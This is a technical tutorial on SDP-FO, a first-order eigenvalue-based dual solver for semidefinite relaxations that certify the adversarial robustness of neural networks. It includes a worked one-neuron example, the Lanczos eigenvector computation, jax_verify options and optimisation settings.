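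The repair is crude in that it adds the same amount to all N + 1 weights, so it raises the bound more in larger networks. The four-layer digit classifier of Raghunathan and colleagues has N + 1 = 1,135, so a smallest eigenvalue of −0.01 would add about 5.7 to the bound. On the images that their SDP certified, the right class still led by 4.5 on average after a PGD attack. An eigenvalue this close to zero can therefore prevent certification, and in a network with 10,000 activations it would add about 50.

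The redundant weights κ are worth keeping because they smooth the optimisation, especially in the early steps. With κ fixed at zero, f reduces to c plus ½(N + 1) times the largest eigenvalue of M, if that eigenvalue is positive. Dathathri and colleagues report that positive eigenvalues of M then cause large spikes in the objective. With κ available, the solver can add weight only to the activations that need it.

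### A network with one neuron

A small example has a single input x between −1 and 1, one neuron y = ReLU(x), and the objective φ = 2y − x. The objective equals x for positive x and −x for negative x, so φ = |x|, and the true maximum is 1, reached at x = 1 and x = −1. We also use the box [−1, 1] for y, which is wider than y's true range of 0 to 1 but is valid and avoids rescaling. Here N = 2 and v = (1, x, y).

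With all the multipliers in λ at zero, 𝓛 is just 2y − x, so c = 0, g = (−1, 2) and H = 0. Whenever H is zero, the best κ has a simple formula, which Dathathri and colleagues prove as their Proposition 2: κᵢ = |gᵢ| for each activation, and κ₀ is the sum of these. The formula gives κ = (3, 1, 2) and a bound of ½ × 6 = 3. The matrix is

diag(κ) − M = [[3, 1, −2], [1, 1, 0], [−2, 0, 2]].

Its smallest eigenvalue is zero, with an eigenvector proportional to (1, −1, 1). Read as a vector v, this is the point x = −1, y = 1, the corner of the box where 2y − x equals 3. No ReLU produces that pair, which violates the constraint y(y − x) ≤ 0 because the left side equals 2. A positive weight on this constraint therefore lowers 𝓛 at that corner.

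Now give that constraint a weight of 2, and give the input's box constraint, x² − 1 ≤ 0, a weight of ½. The Lagrangian becomes

𝓛 = 2y − x − 2y(y − x) − ½(x² − 1),

so c = ½, g = (−1, 2) and H = [[−1, 2], [2, −4]]. Starting from κ = (0, 0, 0), the matrix is

−M = [[0, 1, −2], [1, 1, −2], [−2, −2, 4]].

Its eigenvalues are 0 and (5 ± 3√5)/2, and the smallest is −0.854. The repair raises all three weights to 0.854, so the bound is ½ + ½ × 3 × 0.854 = 1.781.

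A subgradient step on κ improves the bound. If w is the unit eigenvector for s, the derivative of s with respect to κᵢ is wᵢ², so the derivative of f is ½ − (3/2)wᵢ². The squared entries of w are 0.873, 0.025 and 0.102, which gives derivatives of −0.809, 0.462 and 0.347. A step of size 0.5 in the opposite direction gives (0.405, −0.231, −0.174), and clipping the negative entries to zero leaves (0.405, 0, 0). The smallest eigenvalue is then −0.504, so the bound is 0.5 + 0.202 + 0.756 = 1.458. Two more steps of the same size lower it to 1.153 and then 1.090, but the second takes κ₀ to 1.18, past its best value of 1, so the solver has to shrink its steps to settle there.

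| Weights on y(y − x) and x² − 1 | κ | Smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (3, 1, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and ½ | (0, 0, 0) | −0.854 | 1.781 |
| 2 and ½ | (0.40, 0, 0) | −0.504 | 1.458 |
| 2 and ½ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

With κ = (1, 0, 0), the matrix is the product of the column (1, 1, −2) with its own transpose. Its eigenvalues are 6, 0 and 0, no repair is necessary, and the bound is ½ + ½ = 1, which is exact. There is an independent check. Completing the square turns the Lagrangian into

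𝓛 = 1 − ½(2y − x − 1)²,

which never exceeds 1 for any x and y. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are all the combinations of (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0). These two are the true maximisers, x = 1 with y = 1, and x = −1 with y = 0.

In the last row, the uniform repair starts from κ = (0, 0, 0) and adds 0.854 to each of the three weights, a total of 2.56, when adding 1 to κ₀ alone would have been enough. This example also shows the redundancy of κ, since moving the weight of ½ on x² − 1 into κ gives κ = (1, 1, 0) with c = 0, and the bound is still 1.

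A linear program solves this example just as well. The upper edge of the LP's triangle is y ≤ ½(x + 1), which rearranges to 2y − x ≤ 1. The example therefore shows how the dual works, but not how tight it is. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the LP is the tighter relaxation for one ReLU in isolation. Zhang's exactness result suggests that a single hidden layer is also an easy case for the SDP.

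The SDP bound can be tighter than the LP bound only with at least two neurons. For the earlier pair z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with ε = 1 and the objective z₁ + z₂, the LP bound is 3 and the true maximum is 2. A weight of 1/√2 (about 0.707) on each neuron's quadratic ReLU constraint, 0.854 on x₁² ≤ 1 and 0.354 on x₂² ≤ 1 gives c ≈ 1.207. With κ₀ = 1 + √2 and the other weights in κ at zero, diag(κ) − M has no negative eigenvalue, so the bound is c + ½κ₀ = 1 + √2, or about 2.414, the SDP value quoted in the first section. These weights are enough to verify the bound without solving an SDP.

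### Comparison with the earlier SDP

Dathathri and colleagues prove that the best bound from SDP-FO's dual matches the one an interior-point solver would reach on the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, provided both use the same constraints. If its best bound were looser, the dual would not be worth solving.

The relaxation happens when X replaces vvᵀ, just as P does in the earlier SDP. The steps after it are exact. For a fixed λ, the matrix X = ½I strictly satisfies all the constraints on X, so by Slater's condition the maximum over X equals the minimum over κ. The set of allowed X is closed, bounded and convex, and the objective is linear in X and affine in λ, so a standard minimax theorem lets us swap the outer minimum over λ and the inner maximum over X. The swapped problem maximises φ over all X that satisfy the network's constraints, which is the original SDP.

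P has exactly 1 in its top-left corner, while X may have less. Raising that entry of X to 1 can't create a negative eigenvalue, and it doesn't change the objective because M has a zero there. Repairing infeasible points doesn't change f at feasible points, and it gives each infeasible point the value of a feasible one, so the minimum of f is the minimum of the dual.

Nothing in this argument requires the original SDP to have an interior, so it also covers deep networks in which the interior vanishes.

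The proviso about equal constraints matters because the two published formulations differ slightly. SDP-FO replaces the ReLU's equality with an inequality, which could loosen its bound. However, the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues has box constraints on the input and every hidden layer except the last, while the weights in κ cover the last hidden layer too. Real activations always satisfy this extra constraint, but a relaxed matrix may not, so the constraint can tighten SDP-FO's bound. When Dathathri and colleagues compared their solver directly with MOSEK, they chose the constraints so that the relaxations matched.

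### Where the formulation comes from

The eigenvalue form of the dual is much older than neural network verification, and Dathathri and colleagues credit it to two earlier works. In *A Spectral Bundle Method for Semidefinite Programming* (1997, published in a journal in 2000), Helmberg and Rendl sought a way to solve very large SDPs from combinatorial problems. Interior-point methods can't take advantage of the sparsity and structure of the matrices in these problems. Their method applies to SDPs in which every feasible matrix has the same trace (the sum of its diagonal entries).

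The trace matters because of a simple identity. Among all matrices X with no negative eigenvalue and trace a, the largest possible value of ⟨Z, X⟩ is a times the largest eigenvalue of Z. The matrix that reaches it is X = a·wwᵀ, where w is the unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue. The maximisation over matrices therefore collapses to a single eigenvalue. For an SDP with objective matrix C, constraint matrices Aᵢ and right-hand sides bᵢ, the dual becomes

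minimise bᵀy + a·λ_max(C − Σ yᵢAᵢ),

where y is unrestricted and λ_max denotes the largest eigenvalue. Minimising such functions was already an established subject. Helmberg, Overton and Rendl (2014), in *The spectral bundle method with second-order information*, describe several decades of research on it, including work that Overton published in 1988.

If the trace is only known to be at most α, then X = 0 is also allowed, and the penalty becomes α·max(λ_max, 0). Ding and Grimmer use this version and note that it has the same optimal value and solutions as the original dual if α is larger than the trace of every optimal X. Researchers still start from it, for instance in *Heuristic Bundle Upper Bound Based Polyhedral Bundle Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2025).

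In a general SDP, α may have to be guessed. If the guess is too small, it excludes part of the feasible set, so the minimum can drop below the true value and a verifier could certify a network that isn't robust. Here the box makes guessing unnecessary, because it keeps each of the N + 1 diagonal entries of X at or below 1, so the trace is at most N + 1. This bound gives the factor N + 1 in f. With κ at zero, f is exactly the penalised form, apart from the factor ½ that comes from the definition of M. There is often little room to reduce the factor N + 1. For example, an inactive ReLU whose lower bound is zero is at the bottom of its range, which rescaling maps to −1, so it contributes the maximum of 1 to the trace.

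Something very close to f had also appeared in verification two years before SDP-FO. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the effect of an attack on a network with one hidden layer by

D·max(λ_max(M − diag(c)), 0) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0),

where D is the number of inputs and hidden neurons plus one. Their weights c correspond to κ here, and their M is a different matrix that depends only on the network's weights. They obtained the factor D by adding the redundant constraint that the trace is at most D. Because M is the same for every image, they could optimise c during training along with the network, and any value of c gave a valid certificate. The resulting digit classifier came with a proof that no attack with ε = 0.1 could push its test error above 35%. SDP-FO extends the idea to many layers and to networks trained without it. In exchange, it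 has far more multipliers and must solve a new problem for each image and each wrong class.

*Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, by Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, uses an earlier form of this repair to turn the approximate output of any SDP solver into a guaranteed bound. If the dual point is infeasible, the method corrects the objective by the negative eigenvalue times the dimension of the matrix times an upper limit on the eigenvalues of X. In the network problem, the dimension is N + 1 and the eigenvalues of X can also be as large as N + 1, so this formula would give a factor of (N + 1)². Using the trace of X instead of its largest eigenvalue removes one factor of N + 1. For the four-layer classifier and an eigenvalue of −0.01, this reduces the correction from about 6,400 to 5.7.

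The eigenvalue form isn't smooth, and the older works differ mainly in how they handle that. The largest eigenvalue has a kink wherever two or more eigenvalues tie for largest, and minimising it tends to create such ties. In the one-neuron example, the extreme eigenvalue has multiplicity two at the optimum. *Smoothing technique and its applications in semidefinite optimization* (Nesterov, 2004; journal version 2007), the second work that Dathathri and colleagues credit, smooths the function and proves that the number of iterations then grows only as 1/δ, where δ is the required accuracy.

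Helmberg and Rendl's bundle method keeps eigenvectors from the current and earlier steps. Each eigenvector gives a linear function that never exceeds the true objective, and the method combines these functions into a small SDP whose solution is a candidate for the next point. Ding and Grimmer prove that a family of such methods needs on the order of 1/δ³ steps in general, and 1/δ if strict complementarity also holds. Both results assume that the primal and dual optimal solutions exist and form bounded sets, which may be false for deep networks whose SDP feasible set has no interior.

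Dathathri and colleagues used neither approach in their main solver because they found ordinary subgradient steps sufficient for many problems. They suggest the more refined methods as future work, though their released code, jax_verify, offers optional smoothing over the eigenvalues. Each step of any of these methods requires an extreme eigenvalue and its eigenvector. Helmberg and colleagues compute these with a Lanczos-type iterative method, which only multiplies the matrix by vectors and can stop early on steps where a rough eigenvector is enough to improve the model.

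## Finding the eigenvector with passes through the network

At every step, SDP-FO uses the smallest eigenvalue s of the matrix A = diag(κ) − M(λ) and a corresponding unit eigenvector w. It uses s to compute the current bound and w to choose the direction in which to move the multipliers. SDP-FO computes both from a few hundred products of A with a vector, whereas a standard routine would work from the full matrix, which has N + 1 rows and columns. Each product takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards, and the solver never has to store A or M.

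### A subgradient from one eigenvector

The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest value of vᵀAv over all unit vectors v, and w is a vector that attains it. We can differentiate this minimum using Danskin's theorem, which lets us hold v fixed at w and differentiate wᵀAw with respect to the multipliers. The best v shifts when the multipliers change, but vᵀAv is flat around its minimum, so a small shift has no first-order effect.

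With v fixed, vᵀAv is affine in λ and κ, which makes the derivatives easy. For κᵢ, this gives the wᵢ² used in the previous section. For λⱼ, the derivative of s is −wᵀMⱼw, where Mⱼ is the matrix that multiplies λⱼ in M. If s is negative, the derivative of the bound f with respect to λⱼ is therefore

cⱼ + ½(N + 1) wᵀMⱼw,

where cⱼ is the coefficient of λⱼ in c.

Suppose w, stretched to length √(N + 1), has the form (1, x). The derivative is then hⱼ(x), where hⱼ is the constraint function that λⱼ multiplies. If x violates the constraint, hⱼ(x) is negative, and a descent step raises λⱼ. In the one-neuron example, the first eigenvector encoded the impossible point x = −1, y = 1, where y(y − x) is 2. The derivative for that constraint's weight is −2, so the solver raises the weight. In general the leading entry is not exactly 1 and x is not a real point, but the update works the same way.

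An approximate eigenvector is also useful. For any unit vector v, vᵀAv is at least s for all multipliers, so the linear function built from v never exceeds f. If vᵀAv exceeds s by δ at the current multipliers, the linear function is ½(N + 1)δ below f there. The solver can therefore tolerate small errors while optimising, although the factor N + 1 magnifies them.

Because of Danskin's theorem, the solver also doesn't have to differentiate through the eigenvector computation. DeepMind's source code for SDP-FO treats w as a constant, evaluates wᵀAw once more, and computes the gradient of that value by automatic differentiation. Other applications do have to differentiate through such a computation, and *Gradients of Functions of Large Matrices* (2024) derives the extra equations they need.

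### Multiplying by A without storing it

Split v into its first entry v₀ and the remaining N entries, u. From the definition of M,

Av = κ ⊙ v − (gᵀu, v₀g + Hu).

This requires g and Hu. g is the gradient of the Lagrangian 𝓛 with respect to the activations, evaluated at x = 0. It doesn't depend on v, so it only needs to be computed once per step. Hu is a Hessian-vector product. Automatic differentiation can compute it by taking the gradient of 𝓛, forming its dot product with u, and differentiating the result, which gives a vector of N entries without forming H. There is an even simpler way to compute Hu because 𝓛 is quadratic. Its gradient at x is g + Hx, so Hu is the gradient at u minus g.

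An intermediate line in the paper by Dathathri and colleagues has a sign error and gives −Av, but the final expression and the code are correct.

The cost is easiest to see from the entries of H. Before rescaling, with uᵢ for the part of u that belongs to layer i, each layer contributes two terms to Hu:

- λᶜ ⊙ (Wᵢuᵢ − 2uᵢ₊₁), in the entries for xᵢ₊₁;
- Wᵢᵀ(λᶜ ⊙ uᵢ₊₁) − 2λᵈ ⊙ uᵢ, in the entries for xᵢ.

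The product uses each weight matrix once unchanged, as in a forward pass, and once transposed, as in a backward pass. Everything else is entry-by-entry arithmetic, including the rescaling, which multiplies by the half-widths r before and after. General-purpose automatic differentiation adds some computation, and Dathathri and colleagues estimate that a Hessian-vector product takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. Unlike in a real forward pass, no layer needs the previous layer's output, because each layer acts on its own part of u.

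For a convolutional layer, multiplying by Wᵢ means applying the convolution to uᵢ, and multiplying by Wᵢᵀ means applying the transposed convolution, so the solver never has to build the equivalent matrix. For example, the first layer of CNN-A, one of the networks that Dathathri and colleagues verified, applies 16 filters of 4 by 4 pixels with a stride of 2. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the filters have 768 weights in total, while the equivalent matrix would have more than 11 million entries, about 98% of them zero. DeepMind's code passes convolutional layers directly to JAX's convolution routine and accepts any other affine layer as a function.

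### The Lanczos algorithm

The Lanczos algorithm turns these products into an eigenvalue estimate. hessian_eigenthings' *top k eigenvalues*, the documentation of a library for analysing neural networks, sets out the recurrence. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a random unit vector q₁.
2. Multiply the latest vector by A to get Aqⱼ, and record αⱼ = qⱼᵀAqⱼ.
3. Subtract from Aqⱼ its components along qⱼ and qⱼ₋₁. Record the length of the remainder as βⱼ, and divide by it to get the next unit vector, qⱼ₊₁.
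4. After k rounds, put the α values on the diagonal of a k-by-k matrix T and the β values on either side of the diagonal.
5. Compute the smallest eigenvalue of T and its eigenvector z with a standard routine. The eigenvalue is the estimate of s, and z₁q₁ + … + z_kq_k is the estimate of w.

The vectors q₁ to q_k are perpendicular to one another and span the same space as q₁, Aq₁, ..., Aᵏ⁻¹q₁. Within that space, A acts as the small matrix T, so the estimate is the lowest value of vᵀAv over the unit vectors in the space. It is never lower than s and never rises as k grows. Subtracting two components in step 3 is enough because A is symmetric, which in exact arithmetic makes Aqⱼ perpendicular to every vector before qⱼ₋₁.

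The one-neuron example can be worked by hand. With κ = (0, 0, 0), the matrix was

A = [[0, 1, −2], [1, 1, −2], [−2, −2, 4]].

If the algorithm starts from q₁ = (1, 0, 0) rather than a random vector, the first product is (0, 1, −2), so α₁ = 0, β₁ = √5 and q₂ = (0, 1, −2)/√5. The second product gives α₂ = 5 and leaves no remainder, so the algorithm stops. The matrix T is [[0, √5], [√5, 5]], and its smaller eigenvalue is (5 − 3√5)/2, or −0.854, which is exactly s. The corresponding eigenvector gives w = 0.934q₁ − 0.357q₂ = (0.934, −0.160, 0.319), the vector used for the subgradient step in the previous section.

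Stopping after one round would have given an estimate of 0 for s and a supposed bound of 0.5, below the true maximum of 1. An unfinished Lanczos run always errs in this unsafe direction, so its value alone does not prove a bound.

Šimonová and Tichý (2022) note in *When does the Lanczos algorithm compute exactly?* that rounding errors also usually make the computed vectors stop being perpendicular quickly. The algorithm then tends to repeat directions it has already found, and T acquires spurious copies of the same eigenvalue. The usual fix is to subtract from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones. DeepMind's code always does this, while hessian_eigenthings does it automatically only up to 50 rounds. With 200 vectors of length 10,000, this subtraction adds about 4 million multiplications per round, which is little for a GPU.

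The speed of convergence depends mainly on the ratio γ, which is the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues divided by the distance from the second smallest to the largest. By the classical analysis, when γ is small, each round shrinks the error in the eigenvalue by a factor of about e^(4√γ). Ten rounds reduce the error more than fiftyfold if γ is 0.01, but the same reduction takes a hundred rounds if γ is 0.0001.

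The size of the matrix matters much less. A random starting vector has a smaller component along w in a larger space, but the number of rounds needed to make up for this grows only with the logarithm of N, so 200 rounds can be enough for a matrix with 10,000 rows.

Minimising f tends to make γ smaller by pushing the smallest eigenvalues together. Large multipliers on the quadratic constraints can also hurt by raising the largest eigenvalues. The eigenvalue estimate loses less accuracy than the eigenvector estimate, since a mixture of eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues has nearly the same vᵀAv. SDP-FO needs an accurate eigenvalue more than an accurate eigenvector, because such a mixture still gives a good linear approximation of f.

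### Memory and time per step

Lanczos stores k vectors of about N numbers each. The table compares the memory this takes with the memory for a dense M, at 4 bytes per number and k = 200.

| Activations | Lanczos vectors | Dense M |
|---|---|---|
| 1,135 | 0.9 MB | 5 MB |
| 10,000 | 8 MB | 400 MB |
| 20,000 | 16 MB | 1.6 GB |
| 100,000 | 80 MB | 40 GB |

The rest of the solver's state takes little memory. Each activation has at most five multipliers, counting κ, so a network with 10,000 activations has at most 50,000, which take up 0.2 MB. The Adam optimiser stores two more numbers for each multiplier. The passes through the network take about as much memory as they would in training on a single image.

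Dathathri and colleagues write that a first-order method reduces memory from N⁴ to N², and that avoiding M then saves "another quadratic factor". The second saving is actually a factor of N/k, from N² to Nk, which is 50 in the second row of the table. A dense M of that size would fit comfortably on a modern GPU, so memory is a good reason to avoid storing M only for networks several times larger.

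Speed alone is a good reason to use Lanczos iterations instead of an exact eigendecomposition. On CNN-A-Mix, a version of CNN-A trained on both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, Dathathri and colleagues report about 0.1 seconds for 200 Lanczos iterations and 5 minutes for an exact eigendecomposition. (Their main text gives 0.2 seconds per step for a large convolutional network.) Over 10,000 optimisation steps, Lanczos would take about 17 minutes and exact eigendecomposition about 35 days.

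For the decoder of the paper's autoencoder, Lanczos takes 0.2 seconds, twice as long as for the other network, while an exact decomposition takes 2 hours, up from 5 minutes. The paper gives both networks about 10,000 activations, but the decoder's listed layers imply almost 27,000. Its last layer has a stride of 1 and outputs a 28-by-28 image, so the layer before it must have 28 × 28 × 32 = 25,088 activations. An exact decomposition takes time proportional to N³, so the larger count predicts a slowdown of about 19 times, not far from the observed 24.

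Dathathri and colleagues correctly say that each step takes a constant number of forward and backward passes, but the constant is large. With 200 Lanczos iterations, each requiring about two forward and backward passes, one step takes about 400. The number of Lanczos iterations therefore largely determines the running time.

### The options in jax_verify

*jax_verify* is a JAX library of verification methods, including SDP-FO, interval arithmetic and CROWN. Its central function for SDP-FO is `dual_fun`, which takes a verification problem and a set of multipliers and returns the value of f. Applying JAX's gradient function to `dual_fun` gives the subgradient. Users can run the whole optimisation with `solve_sdp_dual_simple`, which has a stable interface, or `solve_sdp_dual`, which has more settings. The table lists the documented options that affect the eigenvector.

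| Option | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `n_iter` or `n_iter_lanczos` | 30, or 100 in the simple solver | Number of Lanczos iterations |
| `exact` | off | Makes `dual_fun` use a full eigendecomposition |
| `use_exact_eig_train` | off | Uses a full eigendecomposition at every optimisation step |
| `use_exact_eig_eval` | on | Uses one for the periodic checks and the final bound |
| `eval_every` | 1,000 steps | Interval between periodic checks |
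| `scl` | −1 | If positive, blends several eigenvectors instead of using one |

All the default iteration counts are below the 200 that Dathathri and colleagues timed. The code always runs the full number of iterations and doesn't check whether the estimate is accurate enough, so the user has to judge that.

In exact mode, the code builds A by multiplying it with every column of the identity matrix, then decomposes the result. This takes N + 1 products and at least the memory of a dense matrix. Because `use_exact_eig_eval` is on by default, a run of 10,000 steps includes ten periodic checks and a final one. At 5 minutes each, these would take 55 minutes on CNN-A-Mix, more than three times as long as the optimisation. Setting `eval_every` higher than the number of steps leaves only the checks at the first step and at the end. Turning exact evaluation off saves more time, but the returned value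 is then only a Lanczos estimate.

The `scl` option is meant to smooth the objective by giving weight to several of the lowest eigenvalues, which the code does by adding up their eigenvectors. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the sum depends on which signs the routine returns. Nesterov's smoothing avoids this problem by averaging the matrices wwᵀ, in which the sign cancels. The option is best seen as an experiment, and a comment in the code leaves open whether the gradients are better.

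The documentation for `solve_sdp_dual_simple` says that its default optimiser, Adam, has a learning rate of 10⁻³, but the source code sets it to 10³, a million times larger. It is safer to pass a different optimiser.

Google DeepMind's *jax_verify* code can build the whole problem from a network written as a JAX function, even one with skip connections, so users don't have to write the Lagrangian themselves. Because the repository has been read-only since October 2024, anyone using it now will probably have to install an older version of JAX or update the code.

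### Too few iterations, or a tie

Too few Lanczos iterations make the bound look better than it is. The clearest sign is a gap between the value the solver reports during optimisation and the exact value at the same multipliers. On CNN-A-Mix, Dathathri and colleagues found an average gap of 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.07. With 10,000 activations, this corresponds to an eigenvalue error of only about 0.00003. The gap is almost a quarter of the average distance of 0.60 between the verified bound and the best attack. Dathathri and colleagues call it small by comparison, but it is enough to change the verdict on an image whose bound is close to zero.

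When an exact evaluation would take too long, one can double the number of iterations and compare the bounds. The code uses the same random starting vector unless the user changes the seed, so apart from rounding error, the estimated eigenvalue can only fall and the bound can only rise. If the bound rises noticeably, the original number of iterations was too low. A Lanczos bound is certainly wrong if it is below a value of φ that a PGD attack has reached, as with the value of 0.5 in the one-neuron example.

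Another sign is an eigenvector that keeps changing direction from one step to the next. With diagnostics switched on, `solve_sdp_dual` records the cosine similarity between each eigenvector and the previous ten. Values that stay well below 1 while the multipliers barely move can mean that Lanczos has not converged, or that the smallest eigenvalue is repeated or nearly so. More Lanczos iterations help only in the first case.

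Telling the two apart requires several of the lowest eigenvalues. Lanczos is poorly suited to this because, in exact arithmetic, it finds only one eigenvector for a repeated eigenvalue. On a small network, running the optimisation in exact mode with diagnostics enabled records the 19 smallest eigenvalues at each step, which makes ties easy to spot.

When the smallest eigenvalue is tied, any of its eigenvectors still gives a valid subgradient, as Dathathri and colleagues note. But different eigenvectors can give very different directions, and some are useless. At the optimum of the one-neuron example, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and has two independent eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0). If the repair term counts as active, the first gives a subgradient of zero for κ and for the weights on both quadratic constraints, which correctly indicates that the bound can't be improved. The second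 gives −¼, −¼ and ½ for the three entries of κ, and −½ for the weight on x² − 1. A step of size t in the opposite direction raises the bound from 1 to at least 1 + ¾t.

When eigenvalues are nearly tied, the solver can keep stepping back and forth without improving the bound, even if every eigenvector is computed to full precision. Smaller steps reduce this problem because the bound rises only in proportion to the step size.

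## Running the optimisation

Dathathri and colleagues put the core of SDP-FO at about 100 lines of JAX code. For one image and one wrong class, it runs as follows:

1. Compute lower and upper bounds on every activation by interval arithmetic or CROWN, and rescale the activations to [−1, 1].
2. Build the Lagrangian 𝓛(x, λ), with coefficients c(λ), g(λ) and H(λ).
3. Set every multiplier in λ to zero. Set κᵢ = |gᵢ| for each activation, and κ₀ to the sum of these.
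4. Run the Lanczos algorithm on A = diag(κ) − M(λ) to estimate the smallest eigenvalue s and its unit eigenvector w.
5. Compute f = c(λ) + ½ Σ max(κᵢ − s, 0), and keep the multipliers if this is the lowest value so far.
6. Replace s by wᵀAw in this formula, hold w fixed, and differentiate with respect to λ and κ.
7. Update λ and κ with a gradient-based optimiser, then set any negative entries to zero.
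8. Go back to step 4, unless the bound is below zero or the step limit has been reached.
9. Recompute the smallest eigenvalue accurately at the best multipliers, and report the resulting bound.

The ½ in step 5, which the printed algorithm omits, also affects the multipliers' final values. In the one-neuron example, where the true maximum is 1, the printed version's bound can't get below √2, about 1.41, however long it runs.

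### Starting values

With λ at zero, the quadratic constraints drop out of the Lagrangian. For a robustness query this leaves H = 0, and the best κ then has the closed form used in step 3, which is Proposition 2 of Dathathri and colleagues. To prove it, split v into its first entry v₀ and the rest, u, and complete the square:

vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v = Σ κᵢ(uᵢ − gᵢv₀/κᵢ)² + (κ₀ − Σ gᵢ²/κᵢ)v₀².

The sums run over the activations with gᵢ ≠ 0, since the others can have κᵢ = 0. The expression is non-negative for every v exactly when κ₀ is at least Σ gᵢ²/κᵢ. Choosing the smallest such κ₀ leaves ½ Σ(κᵢ + gᵢ²/κᵢ) to minimise. Each bracketed sum is at least 2|gᵢ|, with equality when κᵢ = |gᵢ|.

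The starting bound is therefore c + Σ|gᵢ|, the maximum of the linear function c + gᵀx over the box. Interval arithmetic would give the same bound for φ from the last hidden layer's ranges. SDP-FO keeps the best bound it finds, so its final bound can't be worse than this, apart from numerical error.

The first few subgradient steps from this point may achieve little, though. At the start, g and κ are zero for every activation outside the last hidden layer, and each of these activations gives A a zero eigenvalue. In CNN-A, the last hidden layer has only 100 of the roughly 10,000 activations, so the smallest eigenvalue is repeated thousands of times, and Lanczos returns a more or less random mixture of the tied eigenvectors.

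Any other non-negative starting point is valid. jax_verify's `solve_sdp_dual` accepts one through its `init_dual_vars` option, so a user could start from the multipliers found for another wrong class on the same image. If φ is quadratic, as for the autoencoder, H is not zero at the start and the closed form is no longer optimal, but the eigenvalue repair still makes the first bound valid.

### Pushing κ towards zero

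If the dual has an optimal solution, it has one in which κ₀ is the only non-zero entry of κ, because the matching box multipliers can take over the weight of the others. The problem then reduces to minimising c + ½κ₀ while the matrix

[[κ₀, −gᵀ], [−g, −H]]

has no negative eigenvalue. When H is invertible, the best κ₀ is −gᵀH⁻¹g, and the bound is the peak of a quadratic that curves downwards in every direction.

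At the start H is zero, so no value of κ₀ can satisfy the matrix condition unless g is also zero. A solver that used only κ₀ would have to rely on the uniform repair, and its first bound would be at best c + √N‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g. With all of κ available, the first bound would be c + Σ|gᵢ|. If g has 100 non-zero entries of equal size and N is 10,000, the solver that used only κ₀ would add ten times as much to c. The redundant weights therefore help early on, even though they can be zero at the end.

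Dathathri and colleagues tried two ways of removing the entries κ₁ to κ_N, and found that each occasionally improved the final result. One adds their sum to the loss as a penalty, and the other fixes them at zero partway through the optimisation. The corresponding options in jax_verify, `kappa_reg_weight` and `kappa_zero_after`, are both off by default. Fixing the entries at zero is harmless in principle only if every activation has its own box multiplier. If the last hidden layer has none, leaving its entries free is safer.

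### Learning rates and step counts

In theory, plain subgradient steps that shrink at a suitable rate converge to the optimum because the problem is convex. But Dathathri and colleagues needed adaptive optimisers to keep the run stable, and used Adam for fully connected networks and RMSProp for convolutional ones. Both divide each multiplier's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and Adam also averages the gradient itself over recent steps. They started the learning rate at 0.001 and divided it by ten twice, a schedule that the convergence theorem does not cover.

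Scaling matters for the multipliers on the quadratic ReLU constraints. On the four-layer digit classifier, their gradients were around 1,000 while their final values were around 0.01. A plain gradient step at a rate of 0.001 would move such a multiplier by about 1, a hundred times its final value. Adam moves it by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, but 0.001 is still a tenth of the final value. Dathathri and colleagues therefore used a rate ten times lower for these multipliers on all the fully connected networks, though the convolutional networks didn't need it. Without this change, they still got meaningful bounds on the fully connected networks, but the optimisation was much less stable.

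They also mention adjusting the rate for κ₀ on some networks, but give no figure. A higher rate would make sense, because κ₀ may have to change much more than the other multipliers. With an adaptive optimiser, changing it by 10 takes about 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.001, and about a million after the rate is cut for the second time.

| Networks | Optimiser | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Adam | 15,000 |
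| Convolutional, handwritten digits | RMSProp | 60,000 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | RMSProp | 150,000 |

The defaults in `solve_sdp_dual` are quite different from the published settings. It runs for 10,000 steps with an annealing factor of 1, so the learning rate never falls unless the user changes that factor. Anyone trying to reproduce the published results has to set the schedule by hand.

### When to stop

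The solver can stop once its bound is below zero, but that bound comes from Lanczos and may be slightly too low. It is sensible to wait until the bound is below zero by a small margin, or to run the accurate check as soon as it drops below zero and continue if the check fails. The documented options of jax_verify don't include an early stop, so users have to add one themselves.

Early stopping saves time only on queries that succeed. A query is unnecessary if a PGD attack has already succeeded, so the slowest cases are those in which the attack fails but the relaxation is too loose to certify the image. SDP-FO then runs for its maximum number of steps, because a subgradient method produces upper bounds on the SDP's optimum but no lower bound that would show that certification with this relaxation is impossible. Some alternatives do provide such information.

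### Would another first-order method do better?

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper by Dathathri and colleagues neither cited existing first-order SDP solvers nor compared SDP-FO with them. The reviewer listed work by Monteiro, by Lan, Lu and Monteiro, by Wen, and by Arora and Kale. The reviewer raised the score after reading the reply, which addressed all the concerns, according to the meta-review. The published version discusses these methods and recommends several for future work, but reports no experiments with them.

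Its one direct comparison is with MOSEK, on ten queries to the four-layer classifier. SDP-FO's bounds were 0.10 above MOSEK's on average, so a better optimiser could gain little there. The reviewer's question matters more for the convolutional networks, where the SDP's true optimum is unknown. It still seems unanswered, since the published tests of the newer general solvers discussed below are on other kinds of SDP.

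In the following table, n is N + 1, m is the number of constraints, and δ is the required accuracy, which each method measures differently.

| Method | Main storage | Main work per step | Convergence | Valid bound midway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subgradient | Multipliers and Lanczos vectors | One eigenvector | 1/δ² steps | Yes |
| Spectral bundle | Multipliers, a set of eigenvectors and about m further numbers | One or more eigenvectors and a small SDP | 1/δ³ steps in general, faster under extra conditions | Yes |
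| Nesterov smoothing | Dense n-by-n matrices | A matrix exponential, about n³ operations | √(log n)/δ steps | Yes |
| Alternating directions | Dense n-by-n matrices | A full eigendecomposition, about n³ operations | Linear near the optimum, under strict complementarity | After repair |
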